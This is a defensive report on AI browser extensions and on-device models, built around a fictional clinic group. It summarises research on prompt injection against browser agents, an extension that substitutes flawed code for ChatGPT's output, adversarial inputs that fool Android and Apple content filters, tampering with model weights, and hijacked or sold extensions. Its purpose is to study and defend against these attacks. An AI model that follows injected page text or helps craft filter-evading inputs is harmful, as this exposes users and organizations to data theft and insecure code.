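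Their extension needs access to the clipboard, a content script on the ChatGPT page and a connection to the attacker's server. Many popular extensions request more permissions. When a user asks ChatGPT for code, the extension lets the request through unchanged and sends a copy to the server, where a second model writes a version with a security flaw. The page shows ChatGPT's real answer, but when the user presses the "copy code" button, the extension puts the flawed version on the clipboard. If an answer contains several pieces of code in the same language, the extension can't match them to the flawed versions, so it leaves the real code unchanged.

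Thirteen people did two short programming tasks with the extension installed, and ten of them handed in code with both planted flaws. In a second experiment, the attacker changed the standing instructions in the user's ChatGPT account instead of using an extension, and seven of eight people handed in code with both flaws. Only two of the 21 participants noticed anything odd. One handed in flawed code anyway, and the other handed in clean code but thought the clipboard still held something from the previous participant.

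The study is small and has no comparison group that worked without the attack, and its ChatGPT experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The model's age matters less for the extension than for the account settings, because the extension's flawed code doesn't come from ChatGPT, so better refusals by ChatGPT wouldn't stop it. The participants were mostly graduate students with security training, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results, though people may take less care over a test exercise than over code they intend to use.

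People could catch most substitutions by comparing the pasted code with the answer on the screen, but few do. Ryu and colleagues point out that swapping a semicolon for a look-alike character can create a flaw. They also suggest scanning code automatically before people use it, which can catch flaws regardless of their source. Scanners miss some flaws and raise false alarms, so someone who understands the code still has to judge the results.

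### Site limits, confirmation and separation

The simplest defence is to restrict which sites an assistant can access. In the 2025 pilot, users could grant or revoke Claude's access site by site, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. Administrators can set similar limits for a whole organization. None of the published tests measures the effect of site limits separately, but the argument for them is strong because a model can't act on a site it can't open. Site limits work less well when a permitted site carries other people's text. Even if the clinic group restricted its extension to the patient record system, it would still have the problem of the referral letter.

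Confirmation requires a person to approve the model's action before it takes effect. In the pilot, Claude asked the user before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. The testers ran all their attacks in "autonomous mode", so how much this helped is unknown. Confirmation also depends on the user reading each request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

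Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default, though users can switch it off. A second model, called a classifier, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. In the gardening example, it should stop the calendar entry. A mismatch would be harder to detect if the man had asked Claude to "deal with my email", because almost anything done in an inbox fits that request. The classifier also creates a privacy problem. According to Anthropic's safety guide, the classifier can see the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy. On a clinic laptop, that screenshot could show a patient's record.

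Separating trusted from untrusted text is the most direct defense against prompt injection, but also the hardest to make reliable. Anthropic uses probes that scan web content for likely injections before Claude acts on it and warn the model when they find one. The November 2025 probes cut the success rate of the newer red-team attacks against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. In a coding test for the Fable 5.1 system card, an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Later probes cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, compared with 31 without probes.

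Warning a model about injections may not be enough to stop it from following them. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to look for injections in web pages and, separately, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test.

Separate detectors have a different weakness, which is false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose detector in the study, wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged only 1.35% of clean pages when it read their HTML. But if one page in a thousand contains an injection, even the small detector would raise about 13 false alarms for every real injection, and users who see that many will soon ignore them.

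Defences that do well against fixed attacks can fail against attacks that adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences against attacks that use what the agent sees on the page, such as pop-ups. Against SnapGuard, one of these defences, the attack success rate on one test agent rose from 15.9% to 80.6% once the attacker adapted. The average across defences was about 92%.

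Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both its probes, which check what enters the model, and its classifier, which checks what the model does. Its August results support using them together, at least against the attacks tested. The company still calls prompt injection "a moving target", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. During the pilot, Anthropic advised users to keep Claude in Chrome away from sites with financial, legal or medical information.

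## Theft, tampering and deception of models on devices

Someone who plants text on a web page to mislead an AI browser extension usually can't see the model's weights, because the model runs on a server. An edge model's weights are stored in a file on the device, so anyone who buys the same phone or finds a lost scanner has a copy to work on. This access makes three harms possible.

Security researchers call copying a model's weights model extraction. The device keeps working as before, and the theft mainly harms the company that paid to train the model. Tampering means changing the weights, which harms whoever relies on that device's answers. Someone can also poison a model before its release, but that is a separate problem. To deceive a model without changing its weights, an attacker designs an adversarial input that the model gets wrong, such as a photo with faint changes to its pixels.

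Each attack also requires different access. To extract a model, an attacker only has to read the model's file or the memory on any one device that carries it. To tamper with a model, the attacker must write to the particular device whose answers they want to change. An adversarial input only has to reach the model, so an attacker can send one in a photo without touching the recipient's phone.

If a nurse from the clinic group loses a scanner and the finder copies its image model, this harms the manufacturer but probably not the patients. If someone alters the model's weights and the scanner returns to use, it could stop marking areas that a clinician should look at again.

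### How a copy of the weights helps an attacker

During training, a program measures the model's error and calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. The program uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. Someone who has the weights can do the same calculation for each pixel of an input image, to find whether making it slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake.

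Suppose a toy model scores an image by multiplying each of the image's 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each) by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. An attacker may change each number by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see. An attacker who knows the weights moves every number in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds 0.0001, and together they add about 15. An attacker who doesn't know the weights and picks directions at random typically moves the score by only about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel out. Real networks aren't simple sums, but for small changes they are often similar enough for the same approach to work.

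*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 papers on attacks and defences. In one of the studies, researchers converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form that allows gradient calculations. Attacks that used the gradient succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without it.

That gap exaggerates how much secrecy helps, because better methods exist for attackers who can't see the weights. Hiding the weights slows an attack but doesn't rule it out. In another experiment from the review, researchers recorded an app model's answers, trained a substitute to imitate it, and used the substitute to design inputs that fooled the models in ten real apps 66.6% of the time. A third team got past an Android malware detector in 99% of cases, with an average of 77 queries.

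### Google's image-warning model

SafetyCore, the Android service that detects nudity, is a good test case because some people have a reason to defeat it. When an app requests a check, SafetyCore's model examines the image and returns four scores. If the model finds nudity, Google Messages blurs the picture and shows a warning. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, the warnings are on by default for children with supervised accounts and for signed-in teenagers. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* says the classification happens only on the device and Google doesn't receive the results. Checking the pictures on a server would prevent attackers from getting the model, but would require sending private photos to Google.

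In September 2025, Guyomard and colleagues at the company Skyld AI reported recovering the model from a Pixel 6 phone, where the file was not encrypted. They rebuilt the model in a form suited to calculating gradients and found that the precision lost to quantization made no significant difference. They then slightly altered three harmless images and sent them to an Android device, where Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity.

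The researchers say the same method can hide explicit images from the filter, but for ethical reasons they don't show it. Their demonstration in the real app covers only false alarms, with three images and one version of the model. They conclude that an attacker can bypass the filter "regardless of the input", which goes further than this evidence, since they give no success rate for a larger set. The altered images are also fragile, because common photo compression removes part of the added pattern. Still, there is no sign in the method that hiding an explicit image would be much harder than triggering a false alarm.

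The team also tried and failed to reconstruct typical training images from the weights. In this case, extracting the model exposed the filter to attack but did not reveal anyone's photos.

Encryption would have made the file harder to find and read in storage. But the inference engine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone with root access could still have copied them from memory. Someone with root access can also copy a model that an app downloads straight into memory and never stores.

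The attacker also doesn't need root access to the victim's phone. Guyomard and colleagues say all Android devices share the same SafetyCore model, so an attacker can use a copy from their own phone to prepare images that fool the model on other phones. These images may not work on a new version of the model, but an attacker could then extract that version and prepare new ones.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that 41% of 1,468 Android apps that ran models on the phone left them unprotected. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Searching the app packages worked well, but techniques for copying models from memory, which had succeeded in the laboratory, often failed on real apps. So encryption does stop some people, but it can't be relied on against a skilled attacker with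 root access.

Some developers compile the model into machine code, so there is no separate model file to find. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) recovered nearly identical models from 88 such programs. It also recovered rougher copies, with an average accuracy of 72%, from eight programs with quantized models. An attacker can still use a rough copy to design inputs for attacking the original model.

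### Apple's built-in models

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, surveyed the models that Apple includes in its operating systems. These models run on Apple's CoreML framework and sort text messages, predict battery charging, rank contacts and analyse photos. The researchers collected 1,137 artifacts (model files, compiled models and loose weight files) from six system images and two devices. Many artifacts are copies of the same model for different products, so there are fewer distinct models.

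The researchers could read the weights as plain numbers in 368 of the artifacts, about a third. Apple hadn't necessarily encrypted the rest. The researchers recognized no encryption in any artifact, but some stored quantized weights and others used formats that the scan couldn't interpret. They call 368 a lower bound. Part of the count rests on weaker evidence, because 43 of the 281 weight files behind it passed the test on samples in which every value was the same. A stricter rule that excludes them leaves 238 files.

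The most practical result concerns the filter that labels text messages in Indian English as promotional or transactional. It labelled all 20 messages in the researchers' test set correctly, but changed its answer on 13 when they inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same changed half of the answers. A US-English filter failed on 14 of 20 messages with invisible characters, but the researchers had to use their own version of the step that prepares text for the model, so this figure may not apply to real phones.

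With only 20 messages, a result of 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%, even if the messages had been a random sample of real texts. The researchers also measured the model's labels, not where a phone would have put the messages.

Adding the invisible characters didn't require a gradient calculation, so a sender could try the same trick without seeing the weights. Having the model mainly let the researchers measure how often the trick worked. It's unclear how much a fraudster would gain, because Apple's filters already labelled eight or nine of ten invented phishing messages as transactional before any manipulation. They did so because they sort advertising from other mail and don't check for fraud, so the trick may be more useful to an advertiser.

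The researchers ran a much larger set of tests on 221 copies of models, which produced about 77,000 results they could score. Some models changed their answer every time. But the worst cases include inputs consisting entirely of zeros or extreme values, which someone sending a text or a photo generally could not produce.

They also tampered with two models on a test device. The first decides whether to group events or show the most recent one. Changing 16 bytes (four numbers) in its 208-byte weight file switched the answer to "most recent" on seven of eight test inputs and left the eighth evenly split. The second predicts whether someone will use a widget, and a 64-byte edit reversed its answer on every test input. The researchers saw no integrity check while the altered models ran.

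The test conditions favoured the attacker. The device was an iPhone simulated in software, and it was jailbroken, meaning that someone had bypassed Apple's restrictions to get root access and control over protected parts of the system. The researchers loaded the altered models themselves and saw the predictions change, but they did not see any of Apple's own services act on a changed prediction.

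Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One described a crash when an app loads Apple's hand-gesture model, and the other two described internal build labels and a storage address left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because it considers that the issues don't cross a security boundary. It said of the crash that "it only crashes your own application process". The researchers agree with that assessment. They chose not to report the weight edit because it requires root access, so Apple's reply doesn't address whether the missing check is a security problem.

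### What the sealed system volume protects

Apple keeps system files, including many models, on a separate volume that is normally read-only. According to Apple's *Signed system volume security*, the system stores a SHA-256 hash for the data on this volume and hashes those hashes together, level by level, until a single value covers every byte. Apple calls this value the seal and signs it. Changing one weight in a model on this volume would change the hash of its data, each hash above it, and the seal.

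The device checks the seal at startup and won't start normally if the seal is wrong. Whenever software reads from the volume, the file system also hashes the data, compares the result with the stored hash, and returns the data only if the two match.

This seems to contradict Agyemang and colleagues, who write that Apple's software doesn't check individual data files again when it uses them. According to Apple, the file system does this check, not CoreML. The experiment can't show that the check is missing on an ordinary iPhone, because the researchers suspended the seal before they edited anything. They did find that there seems to be no second check on the weights once the seal is gone.

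The protection fails if an attacker can make the volume writable. The researchers say that on a normal device this requires a jailbreak as well as root access. On the test device, the volume stayed writable until the next restart, which restored the seal and the original predictions, though the researchers argue that an attacker who controls the startup process could make such changes permanent.

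The seal also covers only the system volume. Apple delivers some models as separate downloads that the device stores elsewhere, and apps bring their own models. An attacker with root access can write to some of these places without a jailbreak. Agyemang and colleagues edited only files on the system volume, so their tests don't show what would happen to a model stored outside it.

They recommend checking a hash of each model file when it loads, which would have caught every harmful edit they made. On a jailbroken device, though, the attacker may be able to disable the check as well. Hash checks and signature checks before loading would both be more useful for models outside the sealed volume. A fixed hash would also reject legitimate retraining on the device. Eleven of the artifacts, all copies of three models, have a setting that allows such retraining.

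### When readable weights are a flaw

Apple says the seal removes the need to encrypt a Mac's system volume. Apple's system models are readable because the company chose to protect them only against changes. That is reasonable for many of them, since hardly anyone gains by fooling a model that predicts when a battery will be full, and companies such as Google publish the weights of entire language models.

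Readable weights also benefit users, because outsiders can check what a model does. In a small test, Agyemang and colleagues found that one of Apple's filters for Brazilian Portuguese recognized only 10% of promotional messages, while the Indian-English filter recognized all of them. Without the files, nobody outside Apple could easily have noticed this difference between the two filters. They ran the test on desktop software, so the filters may behave differently on a phone. People who worry about a service that examines their private photos have a similar interest in inspecting it.

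The case for keeping a model secret is strongest when attackers will try to fool it, as they do with filters and face-recognition checks. If the model runs on a server, its maker can limit the number of attempts and may notice someone who sends hundreds of slightly different images. An attacker with a copy can make unlimited attempts without the maker seeing them. The maker of a commercial model could also lose money if it is copied, and weights trained on medical records or personal photos may reveal something about the people in them.

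Hiding a model's weights does not by itself make the model secure. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers at the security organization RSAC misled Apple's on-device language model in 76 of 100 tests, even though, as far as they could tell, users and apps can't read its weights. Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 after these tests.

So readable weights are a flaw if the product is safe only as long as attackers can't practise on the model. It would be sensible to judge SafetyCore's filter on the assumption that anyone determined to get an image past it has a copy of the model. The clinic group has a different priority, which is to know that the weights on its scanners are the ones the manufacturer tested. Few people have a reason to fool a scanner during a home visit, and the secrecy of its model matters mostly to the manufacturer.

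### What each defence stops, and what it costs

Encryption tied to a device or an app is the easiest way to hide weights. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes it as a setting developers can turn on. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (2026), the security consultant Pastuszak tested this protection and found that the app gets its key from Apple's server when it first starts, through a heavily disguised process. Pastuszak could not extract the key, but could attach a debugger to the running app, feed the encrypted model any input and see its prediction. The encryption kept the weights secret in this test, but someone looking for adversarial inputs could still have tested them on the model.

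Samsung's *Securing ML models* explains that a program in the trusted execution environment, the part of the processor meant to be safe even from the operating system, obtains a model's decryption keys only if the device runs trusted firmware. This should keep the keys from someone who has replaced the firmware to get root access. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, the service also checks the app's name, version and developer key before it loads a model. An approved app can still query the model, though. The scheme also needs a server to supply keys and works only on Samsung devices that support it.

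A stronger option is to run the entire model inside the trusted execution environment, so that the operating system never has access to readable weights. But designers built these environments for small tasks. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simple version would delay the start of an answer by up to 11.6 seconds for a language model with eight billion weights. It also couldn't use the phone's AI accelerator, so it would need 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments).

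The system loads and decrypts the weights while the model is working, and it shares the accelerator between the protected and unprotected parts of the device. Compared with an unprotected version that used the same faster loading method, the wait for the first word was 5% to 28% longer on average, depending on the model and the test, and the rest of the answer came 1% to 5% more slowly. The team measured this on a development board, not a commercial phone. The design is meant to protect against an attacker with root access, but not against physical attacks on the memory, which the hardware doesn't encrypt, or attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces. Researchers have broken some trusted execution environments in these ways.

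Other designs save time and memory by doing only part of the work inside the protected area. *MirageNet* (2026) keeps the decryption keys and a small amount of sensitive computation there and leaves most of the data outside. It assumes that an attacker can see the model's architecture, the exposed weights and some of the model's answers. *Amulet* (2025) disguises the weights so that the device can do most of the calculation in ordinary memory, and uses the protected area only before and after that step. It gives a mathematical proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. With *Amulet*, answers take up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected graphics processor.

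Wang and colleagues object that many designs based on disguised weights don't work with quantization, which small devices depend on, and that attackers can use similar public models to fill in what is missing. Some of these designs support quantization, but the second objection is still serious because developers often build a private model by adjusting a public one.

Keeping the model on a server protects the weights from everyone who holds a device, including people with root access, but they can still imitate the model by collecting enough of its answers. The user's data also has to leave the device, and the feature stops working when the connection fails.

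A compromise is to run the model's first layers on the device and send only the intermediate results to the server, which keeps the remaining layers secret. But the intermediate results can still expose the user's data. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reconstructed recognizable images from them, even after 42 layers of processing.

| Defence | Who can't copy the weights | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
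|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption tied to an app or device | Someone who only has the file | Query the model; with root access, often copy it from memory | Keys, and a server to deliver them |
| Whole model in a trusted execution environment | Someone with root access | Query the model; attack the hardware | Memory, some speed, and support from the device maker |
| Disguised weights with a small protected part | Someone with root access, if the disguise holds | Query the model; compare it with public models | Up to 4.8 times the waiting time in *Amulet* |
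| Model on a server | Anyone who holds the device | Query the model and imitate it | A connection, and the user's data leaves the device |
| Model split between device and server | Anyone who holds the device, for the server's part | Copy the first layers | A connection, and intermediate results that can reveal the input |

Scanners that are offline for days can't use either server option. A trusted execution environment would suit them, but the manufacturer would have to build it in, and the clinic group can't easily add it to 60 scanners it already owns. Encrypting the model also doesn't protect the software around it. In one experiment in the review, researchers compromised 82% of 320 apps by altering the code that prepares images for the model, without changing the weights.

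None of these defences corrects the mistakes of an unchanged model. Of the 44 defence papers in the review, 27 are about protecting the maker's intellectual property and none is about adversarial inputs, the subject of about a third of the attack papers. This is partly because Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for work specifically about models on devices, which left out general research on making models more robust.

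The best-known method from that research is adversarial training, in which developers include misleading inputs among the training examples. Guyomard and colleagues point out that this training often makes the model less accurate and that attackers can keep generating new variants. For some attacks on text filters, Agyemang and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of removing invisible characters before the message reaches the model. They haven't tested this, and look-alike letters would need a separate detector.

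## Allowlists for extensions and models

The clinic group can decide which extensions and models its machines run and use an allowlist to enforce that decision, even though it can't correct the mistakes of the model on its scanners or inspect the server behind its summarizing extension.

An allowlist blocks everything it doesn't name, so its advantage over a blocklist is greatest against software nobody in the organization has heard of. If a fake AI assistant appears in the Chrome Web Store, an allowlist stops employees from installing it right away. With a blocklist, they can install it until someone learns of it and adds it to the list.

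Store review can't replace an allowlist, because Google decides only whether to offer an extension to the public, not whether a clinic should let it read patient records. The "Featured" badge marks recommended extensions, but Chrome also installs extensions without it. A permission rule blocks every extension that requests a particular permission, such as reading cookies, but allows any unknown extension that doesn't request it.

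### What an entry can name

How much an allowlist keeps out depends on what its entries identify.

| The entry names | What it still lets through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Anything that uses the name | The impostor called Perplexity Search |
| A publisher | Everything the publisher releases | Urban VPN's publisher, which put the same collection code in seven other listings |
| An extension ID | Every later version | The hijacked Cyberhaven update, described below |
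| An ID and a version number | Different files under the same number, if the host allows it | A model file that someone replaces without changing its number |
| A hash | Nothing but that exact file | Even a security fix needs a new entry |

Allowlisting extensions by ID blocks most impostors, because the ID depends on the publisher's key, while anyone can copy a name or icon. The ID stays the same across versions, but a hash of the extension file changes whenever the file does. Neither covers a model that the extension uses on a server, which the publisher can change without changing the extension.

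### Enforcement in Chrome and Edge

Google's *Managing Extensions in Your Enterprise* (2024) describes the usual method. An administrator blocks every extension by putting an asterisk on Chrome's blocklist, then adds the permitted IDs to the allowlist. Chrome disables any unlisted extension that a user has already installed, or uninstalls it under the stricter "removed" setting. Edge works in much the same way, according to Microsoft's *Allow specific extensions to be installed*.

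Allowlisting an extension only lets users choose to install it. With forced installation, Chrome installs the extension silently, grants every permission it needs, and prevents the user from turning it off. This guarantees that a required tool is present, but new versions can receive more permissions without the user's approval.

Administrators can also limit what a permitted extension does. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* explains that if an extension requires a blocked permission, users can't install it and existing copies stop loading. If the permission is optional, the extension runs and Chrome declines the request. Administrators can name up to 100 sites per extension where it can't insert scripts, read cookies or change web requests. One Google document says that Chrome discards entries beyond that limit, while another says that the whole policy becomes invalid.

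Control over extension versions is more limited. An administrator can set a minimum version, and Chrome disables anything older, but the same policy has no field for a maximum version, a publisher or a hash. To hold an extension at one version, the administrator has to pin it in Google's management console. Pinning works only for force-installed extensions and only for the version in the store at the time of pinning. A pinned extension gets no updates, including security fixes, so Google recommends pinning only as a temporary measure.

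### Which rule wins

In Chrome, forced installation overrides the blocklist. If a force-installed extension turns malicious and an administrator adds its ID to the blocklist, the extension keeps running. The administrator has to remove it from the forced list instead, and Chrome then uninstalls it.

Chrome's combined policy has a default entry for all extensions and can have a separate entry for each extension ID. An extension with its own entry takes its settings only from that entry. If the default entry blocks extensions from the payroll site and a translation tool's own entry only marks it as allowed, the tool can read the payroll site unless the administrator repeats the restriction in the tool's entry. The combined policy also overrides the older, separate lists if an organization has set both. For sites, permitted addresses take precedence over blocked ones, so an administrator can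 block everything and then make exceptions.

Palo Alto Networks' browser for businesses resolves these conflicts differently. A block on a specific extension ID normally overrides forced installation. However, the company's *Browser Extension Security* lists as a known limitation that the block may fail when the administrator has also blocked all extensions by default, which is the setup the company recommends for high security. An organization that relies on such a block in an emergency should try it on a test machine first.

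### A policy for the clinic group

The clinic group could write this policy for its 500 laptops:

- Chrome removes every extension that has no entry of its own.
- Chrome installs the summarizer by its ID and holds it at the version the group last reviewed.
- The summarizer's own entry blocks all sites and then permits the patient record system, plus the publisher's server if the extension needs that to work.
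- Chrome refuses extensions that other programs try to add.
- Edge blocks all extensions, and staff can't install other browsers.
- Five test laptops, with invented patients only, receive new versions of the summarizer immediately.

The group's security officer reviews each update on the test laptops. The officer compares the new version's permissions with the old ones and repeats the traffic test to see what leaves the browser and where it goes. A clinician then checks ten summaries of invented records for omissions. If both are satisfied, the officer pins the other 495 laptops to the new version.

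If reviewing each version takes four hours of work spread over three days, and the publisher releases a version every two weeks, the group spends 104 hours a year on one extension, and its laptops run an outdated version about 21% of the time. Most of that delay is harmless, but when an update fixes a security flaw, attackers can compare the two versions and work out what the flaw was. The group therefore needs a faster procedure for security fixes, in which the officer checks permissions and traffic the same day and the clinician reviews the update later.

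Chrome can pin only the version currently in the store, so if the publisher releases another version during the review, the officer has to start again. If the publisher released a version every two days, a three-day review would never finish. The group could instead ask the publisher for the packages, host them on its own server, and release each version after reviewing it. It would then lose the store's scans of new versions and have to maintain the server.

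Pinning also doesn't prevent changes on the publisher's server, so the clinician should repeat the ten summaries every month or so, even if the version number hasn't changed.

### Approved models and reused names

The scanners need a different kind of list because they are often offline and have no store. Each scanner can hold the hashes of the model files that the manufacturer has approved. Before the inference engine loads a file, the scanner computes its hash and refuses the file if the hash isn't on the list. This check works offline, but the manufacturer has to sign the list, and someone with root access may still be able to disable the check.

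Developers often identify a model only by the name of its Hugging Face repository, which combines the author's name and the model's name. Software that requests a model this way normally gets whatever is there at the time. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that this is dangerous because Hugging Face makes an account name available again after its owner deletes the account. A stranger can then register the name and upload a different model at the old address.

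They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model detects cavities. If the company deletes its account, software that requests the model gets an error, so its developers may notice. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects old requests to the new address and the software keeps working. But if someone else then registers the abandoned name, the redirection stops and the software receives that person's model without an error.

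Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the model, the code gave them access to the environment the model ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist, but the researchers say the underlying problem remains.

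The researchers ran their experiments on cloud services, not phones or scanners, and describe no real attack of this kind. But an edge device or AI browser extension that downloads its model by name has the same weakness. The researchers recommend downloading a specific commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. A stranger's new repository wouldn't contain the old commit, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong model. For sensitive uses, they recommend keeping a checked copy in the organization's own storage, which also protects against the original disappearing.

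### How good the review is

The argument for relying on an allowlist is that a harmful extension or model can't run if someone reviewed every listed item well, the version running now is the one they reviewed, nothing unlisted can run, and a reviewed item stays safe whatever input it receives.

Many organizations rely on the store for part of the reviewing. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) provides the best evidence on how well that works. It covers 366,617 extensions collected from Chrome's store between March 2020 and March 2024, and records which ones Google removed and why.

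Extensions that Google labelled as malware survived a median of 282 days after the release of the offending version. The median for all rule-breaking extensions was 581 days, although this includes some that the researchers only suspected of breaking the rules because they resembled extensions Google had removed. Of the extensions Google removed, 13% were gone within a month and 59% lasted more than a year. Google also seemed to learn little from its removals. The researchers estimated that 86% of the rule-breaking extensions were close copies of an earlier one that Google had taken down.

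These figures don't include extensions that Google rejected before publication, so they don't measure what share of bad submissions gets through. Many of the extensions that broke the rules were also more of a nuisance than a danger. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% were tools that put wallpaper on new tabs. Google's labels are not fully reliable either. The researchers examined 90 widely installed extensions labelled as malware and found no clear reason for the label in 29. But even if the true figure for malware were half of 282 days, a few months in the store without trouble would be weak evidence that an extension is not malicious.

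The researchers looked up 5,647 malware-labelled extensions in VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus scanners. Only 1% had a detection, mostly because 95% of the files weren't in the database. Of the 270 that were, at least one scanner flagged 83, or 31%. A clinic that finds no detections for an extension has therefore learned very little about whether it is safe.

*A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) tested store review with harmful extensions that the researchers wrote. Chrome's store was stricter than Mozilla's and flagged behaviour such as keystroke logging, but it still accepted at least one of the test extensions. Mozilla published a to-do list extension with hidden code that inserted advertisements. These results show that store review can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does.

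An organization's own review can be better because reviewers can consider whether staff need the tool. Google offers a sample procedure with questions about business need, approved alternatives, permissions and whether the publisher is well known. These questions are sensible, but a legitimate product passes them easily, and none of them covers who could push a later update.

The same guide recommends that most organizations avoid long lists and instead set rules for permissions and sites once, with short lists of exceptions, as Google's own IT staff do. This saves a lot of work, and the site rules are worth having in any case, but permissions are a poor filter for AI extensions. Ryu and colleagues' hostile extension, which swapped ChatGPT's code for flawed code, needed few permissions. They point out that ChatGPT for Google, with more than two million downloads, requests much more sensitive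 access. A rule strict enough to block their extension would also block most of the assistants that staff want.

### The Cyberhaven compromise

An approved extension ID guarantees little about the code behind it, as attackers showed in December 2024 with Cyberhaven's Chrome extension. Cyberhaven sells software that helps companies prevent data leaks, and its extension was one that a careful administrator would approve.

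According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attackers sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and approved an application named "Privacy Policy Extension" there on 24 December. The employee's account had Google's Advanced Protection and required a second login step, but Google didn't ask for that step. The attackers never obtained the password. In *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*, the chief executive, Ting (2024), writes that the attack compromised the employee's credentials, but the company's technical account contradicts this.

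The approval let the attackers publish a new version of the extension. They copied a clean version, changed its background script, added a content script and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed Google's review and replaced the official version in the store. Browsers then began to install it as an ordinary update.

The background script contacted the attackers' server for a configuration that named the website to target, which was Facebook on every computer Cyberhaven examined. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension collected the user's Facebook access token, cookies and details of business and advertising accounts, and sent them to the attackers. It also looked for QR codes whenever the user clicked on the page. Cyberhaven thinks this was meant to get past further login checks.

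The code was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December until 2:50 the next morning, just over 25 hours. Cyberhaven's staff detected it at 23:54 on Christmas Day and, Ting writes, removed the package within an hour, but the code stayed active for about two hours after that. The company told affected customers at 10:09 and released a clean version, 24.10.5, as an automatic update. Chrome checks for updates about every five hours, so a computer left on over Christmas had several chances to pick up the bad version, while one that stayed off missed it.

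Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that investigators the company hired identified more than 30 other extensions that the same campaign may have compromised. Those extensions had over 2.6 million users in total, though not all of them necessarily lost data. The list in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* includes several AI assistants, among them TinaMind and Wayin AI. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) traced the campaign back over months.

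An allowlist that identified Cyberhaven's extension by its ID would have allowed version 24.10.4, because the product, publisher and ID were all correct. Google had also reviewed the package. Pinning would have blocked it, and so would the clinic group's three-day review, even if the reviewers had noticed nothing, because the malicious version was gone by then. A rule blocking the extension from Facebook should have prevented this particular theft, but would have left the malicious code in place. However, a company that uses the extension to watch for data leaks has good reason to give it access to every site.

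The delay worked only because Cyberhaven's staff found the problem within a day. Urban VPN Proxy copied conversations for about five months before Koi's findings became public, and the first versions of the DeepSeek impostor were clean. In slow cases like these, a three-day delay doesn't help unless someone examines the update during that time.

Cyberhaven's changes address several of these weaknesses. Its security team must now approve any application that requests access to an employee's account, and it receives a notice whenever a new version appears in the store. The company also planned to host the extension itself, check the installed files with its desktop software, and let customers control when they receive updates.

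### Sold extensions and changing permissions

A publisher can also hand over an extension willingly, as happened with The Great Suspender before its malicious update. A sale can be worse for an allowlist than a hijacking. The extension keeps its ID, the buyer who pushes a bad update is the legitimate owner of the listing, and the old publisher has no reason to watch for strange updates. When Cyberhaven's extension was hijacked, someone inside the company wanted to find the intruder.

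Chrome's policy has no field for the publisher, so an extension stays on the allowlist after it is sold. The clinic group could require notice of a sale in its contract with the summarizer's publisher. For free extensions without a contract, it would have to check the store listing for a new owner at each review.

AI extensions seem more likely than others to change their permissions. In LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026*, 25% of the AI extensions on customers' browsers had done so in the previous year, compared with 4.33% of all extensions. LayerX sells software for monitoring extensions and doesn't explain how it decided which ones count as AI. Many of the changes may be legitimate, since new products gain features quickly, but each one makes any earlier review of the extension out of date.

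### Software outside the list

Sideloading means installing an extension from outside the browser's store, often through another program on the computer. LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2025* (2025) found that 26% of the extensions on its customers' browsers were sideloaded and 17% came from unofficial stores. The two groups probably overlap. Some sideloaded extensions are legitimate parts of commercial software, so the 26% figure does not measure how much malware is installed this way.

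Turning off access to the store doesn't close this route. Google's *Allow or block apps and extensions* warns that users can still sideload extensions when the store is off. A separate setting blocks all extensions by default, and another blocks extensions that other programs add. The clinic group's policy uses both.

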